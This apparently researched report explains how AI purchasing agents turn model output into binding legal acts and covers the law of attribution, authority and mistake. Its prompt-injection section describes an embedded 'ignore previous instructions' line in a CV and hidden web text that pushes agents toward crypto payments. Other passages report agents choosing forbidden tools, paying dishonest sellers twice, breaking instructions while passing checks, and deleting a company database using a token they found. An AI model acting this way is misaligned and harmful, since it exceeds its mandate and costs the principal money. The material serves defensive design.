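# Controlling AI agents that take legally binding actions: authority, identity, rules, records and incident response

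## How a model's text becomes an action, and who is involved

An AI agent is software in which a generative model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. The generative model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, one small piece at a time. By itself, it only produces text. Once a company connects it to an ordering system, a bank account or a mailbox, that text can place an order, issue a refund, end a contract or move money. Rules of attribution determine whose act this is in law, and they often treat it as the act of the company that uses the software.

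Companies already use AI agents to negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), but they still have to work out how much authority to give them. In November, Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that companies can now give an AI agent a budget and rules for choosing products in Amazon's online store for business software.

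In law, an "agent" is a person or company with power to act for another. This report uses "legal agent" for that meaning to avoid confusion with the software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines AI agents by their ability to decide and act towards complex goals with limited human supervision. That definition leaves out the division of labour between the model and the programs around it. This division is important for control because a company can inspect and stop a request from the model before another program carries it out.

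### The furniture maker and its mandate

A fictional furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy materials. The company has written a mandate, a statement of what an AI agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when. Under this mandate, the agent may buy only from approved suppliers, spend at most €5,000 per order and €12,000 per week, and enter contracts of no more than 12 months.

One morning the workshop needs 40 boards. An approved supplier sells them at €12 each, so the order should come to €480.

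### One order, step by step

First, an ordinary program that the furniture maker has written or bought sends the model a prompt. The prompt contains the company's standing instructions, the workshop's request, perhaps the supplier's price list, and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the program offers to the model, with a name, a description and a format for its inputs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists looking up the weather and issuing a refund for a lost order among its examples. Both need the same kind of description, although only the refund changes what someone owes.

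The model then produces a tool call, a structured request asking another program to do something. For the 40 boards it could look like this, in OpenAI's format with the arguments unpacked for legibility:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_0417",
  "name": "place_order",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier_id": "S-014",
    "item": "board",
    "quantity": 40,
    "unit_price_eur": 12
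  }
}
```

The program uses the name to select the tool, the arguments as the tool's inputs, and the call's identifier to match the eventual result to the request. At this point the furniture maker has ordered nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on Claude models, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". A model can also write "I have ordered the boards" without producing a tool call, in which case no order exists.

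OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes a call reliably fit the declared form. This can ensure that the quantity is a whole number, but not that it is the number of boards the workshop wanted. A call for 400 boards would still fit the form if the workshop wanted 40.

Next, the program reads the call and runs the matching code. That code connects to the supplier's ordering system with credentials that the furniture maker has stored, such as a password or an access token (a short piece of data that a system accepts as proof that its holder may do certain things). The model does not need to see these credentials. In Anthropic's design, it receives the tool's description and the result, but never the code behind the tool. The supplier's system checks the credentials and the order form. It does not receive the text that led to the order, so a mistaken purchase looks the same as a sensible one.

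The supplier's system now records a sale, which changes something outside the model. The boards are on their way to the workshop and an invoice will follow. Even if the model then writes that the order was a mistake, the order stands until someone cancels it, which the supplier may not allow. With some forms of payment, even a prompt correction comes too late. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), models paid for data in a digital currency, and revising an answer after a payment had settled did not reverse the transfer.

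Finally, the program sends the result back to the model under the same identifier. Modular, which makes software for running models, documents an interface that rejects a result whose identifier matches no earlier call. The model reads the result and either writes a closing message or produces another tool call, which starts the loop again. A single response can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume it does. The loop does not require a person to look at one order before the next goes out.

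Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's program is usually informed of a call only after it has run. A company that wants to check actions before they happen therefore has to know which tools run on its own systems. An ordering tool like the furniture maker's normally runs there.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) defines the "execution boundary" as the line between a model's decision and the event in the world, and describes it as the only place where enforcement is possible. Many programs let a model's output cross that line without a person seeing it. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where the program calls a model. They found that 48% of the outputs can steer what the program does next or run as code, and that 73% of those outputs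 never reach a person. Most of these systems write software, operate computers or do research, so the figures may not apply to agents that make purchases.

### The four parties

The principal is the person or organisation for whom an AI agent or a legal agent acts. In the boards example, the principal is the furniture maker. The workshop employee who typed the request is also acting for the company, so typing it does not make the employee the principal.

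The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI agent in its own business. The furniture maker is both principal and deployer, but different parties can hold the two roles. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes an Amazon feature that sends a shopper's payment and address details to other merchants to buy their goods. In this case, the shopper is the principal and Amazon is the deployer.

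The provider supplies the model or the AI agent. The two may come from different companies, since many vendors build an AI agent around a model they license. A provider influences how often the model errs and sets the contract terms on which the deployer uses the product, but it usually doesn't know about the furniture maker's €5,000 limit unless someone configures that limit.

The counterparty, here the timber supplier, receives an order with valid credentials. It does not see the prompt, and it sees the mandate only if the furniture maker sends it. Each party therefore has different information, which is one reason why, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, mistakes by such systems raise the question of who is responsible.

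### Why an instruction in the prompt enforces nothing

The easiest way to apply the mandate is to write it into the prompt, with a sentence such as "Never place an order above €5,000." This sentence becomes part of the text that the model continues, and it makes the model more likely to keep orders within the limit. But no component of the system compares the order's value with €5,000. If the model produces a call for €6,000, the program executes it like any other.

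Weng and colleagues call such a rule "prompt-only", meaning the program states it to the model but never checks that the model followed it. With a "code-checked" rule, the program checks the model's output and rejects or repairs any value that breaks the rule. In the 40 systems in their study, 67% of the constraints included in the request to the model were prompt-only.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how much an instruction in the prompt reduces how often an AI agent picks forbidden tools. In each of 200 tasks, the tool that best fitted the request was one the agent had no permission to use. With no guidance, three models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, the rates fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Requests that claimed high rank, such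 as a supposed chief financial officer demanding an urgent $5,000 refund, were especially effective against Claude Haiku 4.5, which picked a forbidden tool in 96% of them without the list and 22% with it. When a separate program withheld the forbidden tools, the models could not pick them, so the rate was zero.

These were small or older models, and the main test forced them to pick a tool, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best current systems. Still, the same sentence in the prompt cut violations by more than 90% in one model and by less than 25% in another, and a deployer could not have known in advance which effect it would get.

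Stronger models do much better. Chen and colleagues gave 12 current models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The three best, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each failed only one task, and none of them overspent or made a wrong payment. The other models did worse. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the buyer already had, models paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Each model ran each task only once, with small budgets, so even a score of 79 out of 80 leaves a real chance of error over thousands of orders.

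A correct result also doesn't show that the model followed its instructions. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks that people delegate to AI agents, 30.6% of the failed attempts passed every check on the outcome and the final response but broke an instruction along the way. *MultiVerse* made solvable tasks harder by adding instructions, so the share is probably smaller in ordinary work. But a purchasing agent that ignores "ask before you order" can still get the right boards to the workshop, with no approval on file.

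### Prompt injection

A model may also receive instructions from people who have no right to give any. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model acts on this line as a command, although the recruiter supplied the CV only as material to judge. In the furniture maker's case, a quotation could contain hidden text saying that the buyer has already agreed to a three-year supply contract.

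The weakness arises because a model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's quotation as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. A conventional database, by contrast, can keep commands and data apart, so that it never executes a customer's name as a command. Developers can mark the quotation as data and train models to give it less weight. David C considers these measures useful but doubts that they will ever remove the problem.

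Attackers have tried this on AI agents that can make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark whose models include several old and small ones, such attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of attacked runs. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by mid-2025, fixed attack texts no longer succeeded against the leading models of the time. But after using a group of cooperating AI agents to search for new attack texts, the paper concludes that the threat remains even for the most robust models it tested. Those tests measured the models alone, without the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models.

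David C concludes from this that designers should assume an attacker who controls the text can do whatever the tools allow, and should limit the tools with safeguards that do not rely on a model. At worst, an attacker could do anything that the furniture maker's stored credentials permit at its suppliers, despite the €5,000 limit in the prompt.

### Two errors that need no attacker

In the wrong-quantity case, the workshop wants 40 boards at €12 each, for €480. The AI agent's tool call is correct except for an extra zero in the quantity, so it orders 400 boards for €4,800.

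In the weekly-total case, the AI agent places three orders of €4,800 each within one week. They total €14,400, which exceeds the weekly limit of €12,000.

### The order of the tasks

Booth and colleagues asked industry how to identify AI agents, how to authenticate and authorise them, how to log their actions and how to limit prompt injection. A company that lets an AI agent buy things has legal questions to answer before it reaches those. The tasks build on each other in this order:

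1. Find which outputs bind the company. A question about the price of boards normally commits nobody, while an order may create a duty to pay. Until the company knows which is which, it cannot tell what it has to control.
2. Settle who bears the loss when one of those binding acts goes wrong. The answer depends on the kind of act, and on the contracts with the provider and the counterparty.
3. Decide what the AI agent may do alone and what a person must approve. The loss that would stay with the company is the best guide to where to set a figure such as €5,000.
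4. Give the AI agent its own identity and credentials no wider than the mandate, which therefore has to exist first.
5. Prove the AI agent's authority to other companies. A supplier can check a mandate only if it can tell which AI agent is presenting it.
6. Place the binding rules outside the model, in a gate that allows, refuses or holds each tool call before it takes effect. The gate needs to know whose call it is checking and under what authority.
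7. Write and test the rules for amounts, sequences and purpose. What a rule can use depends on what the gate can see, such as the value of this order or the total for the week.
8. Keep records of who authorised what. By now there is an identity, a mandate and a decision by the gate to record for every order.
9. Monitor the AI agent's actions, using those records, for the errors that the rules let through.
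10. Respond when the AI agent has acted wrongly. Someone has to notice the error first, and then needs the records to trace the affected orders and separate credentials to shut off this AI agent without stopping the rest of the company's purchasing.

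## Identify which outputs bind the organisation

A binding act creates, changes or ends someone's legal rights or duties. The furniture maker's order for 40 boards can be binding, while a question about their price normally is not. Other outputs are harder to classify, such as an email telling the supplier how many boards the workshop expects to need next year.

The company has to list the AI agent's outputs by their effect on the recipient, because a list of the agent's tools is not enough to identify which outputs bind the company. A tool that places orders does only that, but a tool that sends email can make an offer, end a contract or mislead a supplier, and the tool call looks much the same each time.

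### Making the list

The work needs someone who knows purchasing and someone who can read the program. They first list each way the AI agent uses tools that change something outside the model. Then they add the text it sends to anyone outside the company, and any score or ranking that an employee or another program acts on. Reviewing a few weeks of real messages, or test runs if the AI agent is new, will usually reveal uses that nobody planned.

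For each output they ask seven questions:

- Is it an offer? An offer proposes terms that the other side can turn into a contract by agreeing. A purchase order sent in reply to a general price list is usually an offer, since most legal systems treat the price list as an invitation to order.
- Is it an acceptance? If the supplier has already sent a firm quotation for 40 boards, the same purchase order completes the contract.
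- Is it a notice? A message that ends a contract, renews it or rejects goods can change the parties' rights without any reply.
- Is it a statement that others may rely on? A forecast or an explanation of someone's rights can make the company liable if it is wrong and the recipient acts on it.
- Is it a payment? A payment discharges a debt. In English law, a part payment can also restart the time limit for suing over an old one.
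- Is it a filing? A customs declaration or a tax return goes to an authority that can penalise errors.
- Is it a decision about a person? Refusing someone credit is an example, and so is dropping a self-employed carpenter from the list of suppliers.

The answer to several of these questions can be yes for the same output. The list should also include messages the agent fails to send. Under the UN convention on international sales of goods, a buyer who does not tell the seller about defects within a reasonable time loses the right to rely on them. If the AI agent handles deliveries and fails to send a complaint, the company can therefore lose money.

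Next to each yes, the company should note the recipient, the law that governs the relationship and any contract with the recipient that changes the answer. If nobody is sure whether an output is binding, it is better to treat it as binding until a lawyer has looked at it. Some unnecessary checking of harmless outputs is better than letting a binding one go out with no control.

### Contracts that no person has read

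For over twenty years, US statutes have prevented companies from arguing that an order handled by an automated system does not count because no employee saw it. The main one is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. New York has its own statute, which does not mention such systems.

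UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond to records without a person's review. An AI agent that places orders arguably fits this definition, although the drafters had simpler software in mind. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, which enacts the UETA section of the same number, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The furniture maker's AI agent and a supplier's ordering system could therefore conclude a sale overnight without anyone at either company reviewing it.

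Under Section 14, the ordinary law that applies to a contract still determines its terms. The section removes one defence, but it does not make a price enquiry count as an order.

It also leaves open whose contract it is. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The supplier can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure identified the sender, so the furniture maker's stored credentials become evidence against it. The official comment to section 9 treats an electronic agent as a person's tool, so the agent's actions count as that person's own. The record's effect then depends on the circumstances, including any agreement between the parties.

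The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule in section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter. No one can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the law attributes the agent's actions to the person the contract would bind. E-SIGN has no attribution rule of its own, so a supplier relying on subsection (h) has to find one in state law, such as section 9 of UETA. Secondary sources sometimes cite the rule as subsection (e), which actually concerns whether the parties can keep and reproduce a record.

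Some outputs don't have the effect the company intended. Where a law entitles a consumer to written information, E-SIGN lets a company provide it electronically only if the consumer has consented in the way the Act prescribes. The Act also excludes some notices entirely, including recalls of products that endanger health or safety. If an AI agent emails such a notice, the company may not have met its duty, so the inventory should record the form each output must take as well as its binding effect.

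The furniture maker pays in euros, so national contract law will usually govern its purchases rather than American statutes. That law can reach the same result without a special statute. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted a flight booking that an airline's computer had processed. The court attributed the declarations to the company using the system, not to the system itself.

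#### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the most recent international text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It covers "automated systems", including those whose output nobody can predict exactly, and three of its articles are relevant to the inventory.

Article 5 of the Model Law prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because no person reviewed the actions that formed it. The same protection applies to each individual action. UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the Model Law interprets "action" broadly to include offers, acceptances, demands and notices, and gives the example of an automated message rejecting an insurance claim. A company that lists only its AI agent's orders would miss most of these actions.

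Article 7 sets out two steps for determining whose action it is. The first is to apply any attribution procedure the parties have agreed. For instance, the furniture maker and its timber supplier could agree that an order above €2,000 counts as the furniture maker's only once a named employee has confirmed it. The inventory should then show that an unconfirmed order above that sum does not yet bind the furniture maker to this supplier, though the same output might bind it when dealing with others.

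Without such an agreement, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL wants courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action. The factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from the action, the nature of the contract and the practices of the trade. In the boards example, these all point to the furniture maker. They could point to different parties if a marketplace ran the AI agent, set its limits and earned a commission on each order.

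A party cannot deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The order for 400 boards is therefore still attributed to the furniture maker, even though it wanted 40. But Article 7 leaves the consequences of attribution to other law, including the rules on mistake.

Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot avoid the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. This applies to duties as well as to promises. If the furniture maker must give three months' notice to end a contract and its AI agent gives only one month's, the company has still given too little notice.

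A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to all states in December 2024, but a company's own country may not have enacted it. Before relying on Article 7, a buyer or supplier needs to check UNCITRAL's list of enactments for both of their countries. The 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce has a much wider reach. UNCITRAL counted more than 90 states that had enacted it by 2024.

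### Legal consequences without a contract

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to travel after a death in the family. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

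The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt did not have to prove that Air Canada had promised the lower fare. According to the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, the claim required a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told the customer. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another.

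The ruling is well known, but it is limited authority on AI agents. Sookman cites a report that the chatbot was not built with AI, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care, so a company that could document careful testing might have had a defence. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

The furniture maker's AI agent could cause a similar dispute by emailing the timber supplier that the workshop will need 200 boards a month. If the supplier cuts timber for which it has no other buyer, it may have a claim even though nobody ordered the boards. A court might be less willing to find a duty of care between two businesses than between an airline and a passenger, and much would depend on how firm the forecast sounded, but the email still belongs on the list.

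If an agent deals with consumers, the company may also face action from a regulator. According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, a business is responsible for an AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and to orders to compensate customers.

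The CMA gives the example of an AI agent that processes refunds but overlooks the company's own extended returns policy. Each refusal might look like a routine chat answer, but it denies a customer a contractual right. A furniture maker that also sells to the public would therefore have to list refusals as well as refunds. The guidance covers only UK consumer law, so it does not apply to the purchasing agent's messages to a timber company.

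#### Decisions about people

EU data protection law adds another category, automated decisions about people, which need not involve a promise. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

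In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. Companies had assumed that the rule did not cover a score if somebody else took the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the results to lenders. One lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court reasoned that if it accepted this argument, neither company might owe the applicant the protection of Article 22.

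The inventory therefore needs to take account of how people use an output. Suppose the furniture maker's AI agent scores suppliers for reliability, and some of them are self-employed carpenters. Article 22 protects individuals, not companies, so it can protect a carpenter who trades under his own name. If a purchasing manager drops every supplier that scores below 50 without looking further, the score may already be the decision. If the manager regularly examines the file and sometimes keeps a low scorer, it probably is not. The effect on the carpenter also matters, since losing one small customer may be too minor to count as significant, but losing his main customer probably would count.

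These rules have been changing. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which allow most automated decisions as long as the company provides safeguards, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. In the EU, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The draft would make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. A company that relies on the contract exception needs to check the proposal's current status. Until it has checked, the existing wording is the safer basis for classification.

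### Tool or legal agent?

These rules mostly treat an AI agent as a tool, like a telephone or a vending machine. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Its drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might imply that the software has a will. According to the comments to UETA, the user is responsible because the tool has no will of its own, and the intention needed for a contract comes from "the programming and use of the machine".

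An American case shows why this view is appealing and why it is hard to apply to generative models. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), which Sookman cites, a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer, reasoning that a computer operates only in accordance with the information and directions that people give it. That describes the insurer's computer fairly, but it poorly describes a generative model that adds a zero to the quantity of boards, because no programmer or employee told it to do that.

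In *Contracts and Electronic Agents*, Kis (2004) argued that existing legal principles did not provide a suitable framework for contracts made by software. Proskauer raises the more specific problem that an agent's "programming" and its "use" may reflect different interests. For example, a provider could build a shopping agent that favours sellers who pay the provider, and the user would then be responsible for choices that served someone else. Proskauer doubts that this alone would shift liability to the provider, but thinks that larger conflicts of interest could make it harder to decide who is liable.

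The alternative is to borrow rules from agency law without treating software as a person. Under agency law, when a purchasing manager signs for too much, the company is bound if it had actually authorised the purchase or if its own conduct gave the supplier reason to believe that it had. The company can also choose to adopt an unauthorised purchase afterwards.

The weekly-total case shows when this would matter. If all three orders go to one supplier, the third takes the week's total above the limit. On the tool view, the third order is the furniture maker's act just like the first two, and the weekly limit is an internal matter. On the agency view, the AI agent had no authority to place the third order. But a supplier who received valid credentials and didn't know about the limit could reasonably believe the agent had authority, so the order would normally bind the furniture maker anyway.

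The two views give different results if the furniture maker had sent the supplier its mandate. The supplier would then have known about the €12,000 limit and could hardly have believed that the third order was within it. On the agency view, the furniture maker could refuse that order, whereas on the tool view it would need another argument, such as mistake or a rule like the Model Law's optional Article 8 on unexpected actions. The agency view therefore gives a company more reason to disclose its limits and a supplier more reason to read them.

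The agency analogy and the tool view also differ on what the company knows. A company normally counts as knowing what its purchasing manager learned at work. If only the AI agent has read a supplier's email about a defect, the agency analogy suggests that the company knows about the defect too. On a strict tool view, nobody knows about it, although a court may still hold that the email reached the company. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule that would infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it went into operation, but they left the question to judges.

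Treating an AI agent as a tool can leave a gap where liability requires intention. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised this in a US Senate hearing in autumn 2026. For example, American hacking law applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, and that intention is hard to show when a person's AI agent broke in without being asked.

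Neither approach makes the software pay, since it has no money and is not a legal person. A human legal agent who exceeds his authority may owe the supplier compensation, but when an AI agent does so, the supplier can seek compensation only from the people and companies involved with it. The debate also doesn't settle whether a seller must admit a customer's AI agent to its website, an issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

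#### The FTC chairman's position

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), treated AI agents as tools in his remarks at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. Asked about agents that had reportedly broken into computer systems, he rejected the idea that AI agents "have wills and desires of their own" and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). He added that when companies had spoken of an AI agent breaking loose, the records often showed that someone had told it to do what it did.

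That last claim does not cover every case, because an agent can take an action nobody asked for. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's main database in April 2026. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. The agent was able to delete the database using an access token it found in an unrelated file. People were still responsible for that token and for what it allowed.

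The hammer comparison also doesn't settle who was using the tool. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson reasoned that a provider should not be liable for others' possible misuse of its product unless it knows or has reason to know that they will misuse it. For an ordinary purchasing error, this reasoning suggests that liability falls more on the company that deployed the AI agent than on the company that built the model.

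Brinsa notes that no statute, rule or court decision backs the remarks. They concern the FTC's enforcement of consumer protection law and do not decide whether a timber order is valid. Enforcement policy has also been mixed. In August 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) described an FTC that still pursued false claims about AI products but had cut back on cases over what the products can do. By early October, after that summer's security incidents, the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The investigation reportedly covered safety controls on AI agents.

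The tool view is the more cautious assumption for the inventory. An output stays in the inventory even when the mandate forbids it, because a supplier may be able to enforce an order that the AI agent had no permission to place.

### Ten outputs of the purchasing agent

The classification below applies when the furniture maker has no special agreement with the recipient about attribution or confirmation. "Possibly" means the answer depends on facts the AI agent may not have, so the company should treat the output as binding until someone has checked.

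| Output | Kind | Binding? | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks a supplier for the price of 40 boards | Enquiry | No | Wording such as "send them if they cost €12 or less" could make it an offer |
| Orders 40 boards for €480 from a general price list | Offer | Yes, once the supplier accepts | The company may be able to withdraw the order before then |
| Agrees to a firm quotation for a 12-month supply contract | Acceptance | Yes | A reply that changes the terms is usually a new offer |
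| Tells a supplier that the workshop will need 200 boards a month | Statement others may rely on | Possibly | How firm the forecast sounds, and whether the supplier reasonably acts on it |
| Ends a supply contract | Notice | Yes, if valid | The contract may require a longer notice period or a signed letter |
| Rejects a delivery of warped boards | Notice | Yes, if the defect justifies rejection | If the message is late, the company may lose its rights |
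| Pays an invoice for €480 | Payment | Yes | If the company did not owe the money, it may have a claim to get it back |
| Submits a customs declaration for imported timber | Filing | Yes | The authority may allow corrections, but errors can still bring penalties |
| Removes a self-employed carpenter from the approved suppliers because of a low score | Decision about a person | Possibly | How much the carpenter depends on the work, and whether a person really reviews the decision |
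| Gives the purchasing manager a comparison of three timber companies' prices | Internal advice | No | Sending it to a supplier could make it a statement others rely on |

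## Settle who bears the loss when the AI agent errs or exceeds its authority

Although the order for 400 boards counts as the furniture maker's act, the furniture maker may not have to pay for all of them. UNCITRAL describes attribution as a preliminary step before other rules decide who is liable. Those rules may release the furniture maker from the order, or hold it to the order and leave it to seek compensation from its provider.

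The 360 surplus boards cost €4,320. If the order is binding, the furniture maker loses that sum, less whatever it can recover by using or reselling the boards. If it is not, the supplier has cut and delivered the boards without being paid for them.

### Authority the company gave, or seemed to give

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency, under which a legal agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software does not agree to anything, so courts can apply the rules on authority to it only by analogy, and some of those rules fit better than others.

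Actual authority covers what the principal has told the legal agent it may do and whatever the legal agent reasonably takes that to include. The mandate can supply the express permissions, but the implied ones are awkward because they depend on what the legal agent believed. A court could ask what a sensible human buyer would have inferred from the same instructions, or read the mandate strictly and ignore inferences.

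In the wrong-quantity case, the €4,800 order is within the mandate, which allows any order up to €5,000 from an approved supplier, but it goes far beyond the workshop's request for 40 boards. If authority comes from the mandate, the AI agent made an error without exceeding its authority, and the furniture maker cannot use agency law to escape the order.

Apparent authority fits software better because it depends on what the principal's own conduct leads the counterparty to believe, not on what the legal agent believes. The furniture maker creates apparent authority when it gives the AI agent valid credentials, tells suppliers to expect its orders and pays for them without complaint. The AI agent cannot create it alone. If the AI agent emails a supplier claiming authority to sign three-year contracts, the supplier still needs something from the furniture maker that supports the claim.

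A company ratifies an unauthorised act by adopting it afterwards, either expressly or by behaving as though the contract were valid, for example by sawing the boards into table tops. It normally has to know the important facts. It also has to adopt the whole transaction, so the furniture maker can't keep 40 boards and return 360 unless the supplier agrees.

This rule also carries over well, since it depends on what people did once they knew. The risk is that other software acts before anybody knows. Suppose the AI agent also confirms deliveries and pays invoices. The supplier would argue that the payment ratified the order, and the furniture maker would reply that no employee had seen it. A human legal agent generally can't ratify his own unauthorised act, which supports the furniture maker, but a court might be unsympathetic to a company that chose to automate both ordering and payment.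 An employee who discovers an unwanted order should stop the payment, keep the goods unused and write to the supplier the same day.

### The law of mistake

If the AI agent had authority, the furniture maker can still argue that the order was a mistake. In the American states that have adopted UETA, section 10 covers errors in electronic messages. Its first rule applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other fails to catch an error because it did not, the first party can avoid the order. Suppose the timber supplier had agreed to send back any order above 100 boards for confirmation. If it shipped 400 without doing so, the furniture maker could refuse them, provided that it had followed its own part of the procedure.

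Section 10 also protects a human being who makes an error while dealing with someone else's automated system, if that system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. No contract can remove this protection. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the provision as letting people avoid purchases that a shopping agent made for them. The official comment supports a narrower reading, which limits the protection to a person's own errors and leaves an automated system's errors to the agreed procedure or the general law of mistake. The furniture maker is a company, and its own AI agent added the zero, so this protection does not apply.

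The general law of mistake varies between countries. Where only one side is mistaken, common-law courts usually hold that side to the contract unless the other side knew of the mistake. This rule is difficult to apply when a supplier's computer accepts an order that no person at the supplier has seen.

#### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to answer this in *Quoine v. B2C2*. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Its programmer, Mr Boonen, had set the program to offer ether, a digital currency, at about 10 bitcoin each whenever the exchange had too few orders to indicate a market price. In April 2017, Quoine failed to make necessary changes to its systems, which left the exchange short of orders. The exchange then automatically closed other traders' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available,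 which was B2C2's, roughly 250 times the market rate.

Quoine reversed the trades, although its terms made a filled order irreversible. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. A majority of four judges, including Singapore's chief justice, ruled against Quoine, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

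Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The majority therefore looked at the state of mind of the people who wrote or ran B2C2's program, from the time of programming until the contract was formed. It asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 from unexpected events, so Quoine failed on both points.

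Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had criticised the trial judge's similar approach as unrealistic, since a programmer can't know about a mistake that happens later. But they saw that if the programmer were ignored, the doctrine could not apply to anyone who trades by program. The majority answered that the programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind, not its details. Somebody who discovers a fault later and leaves the program running to profit from it also has the necessary knowledge.

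Quoine had proposed imagining that the traders had met just before the deal, with full information about the prices. The majority rejected this because the traders had chosen a way of dealing that gave them no chance to check a trade before it went through. It also held that a contract is void for mistake at common law only if the mistake concerns one of its terms, and the traders' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

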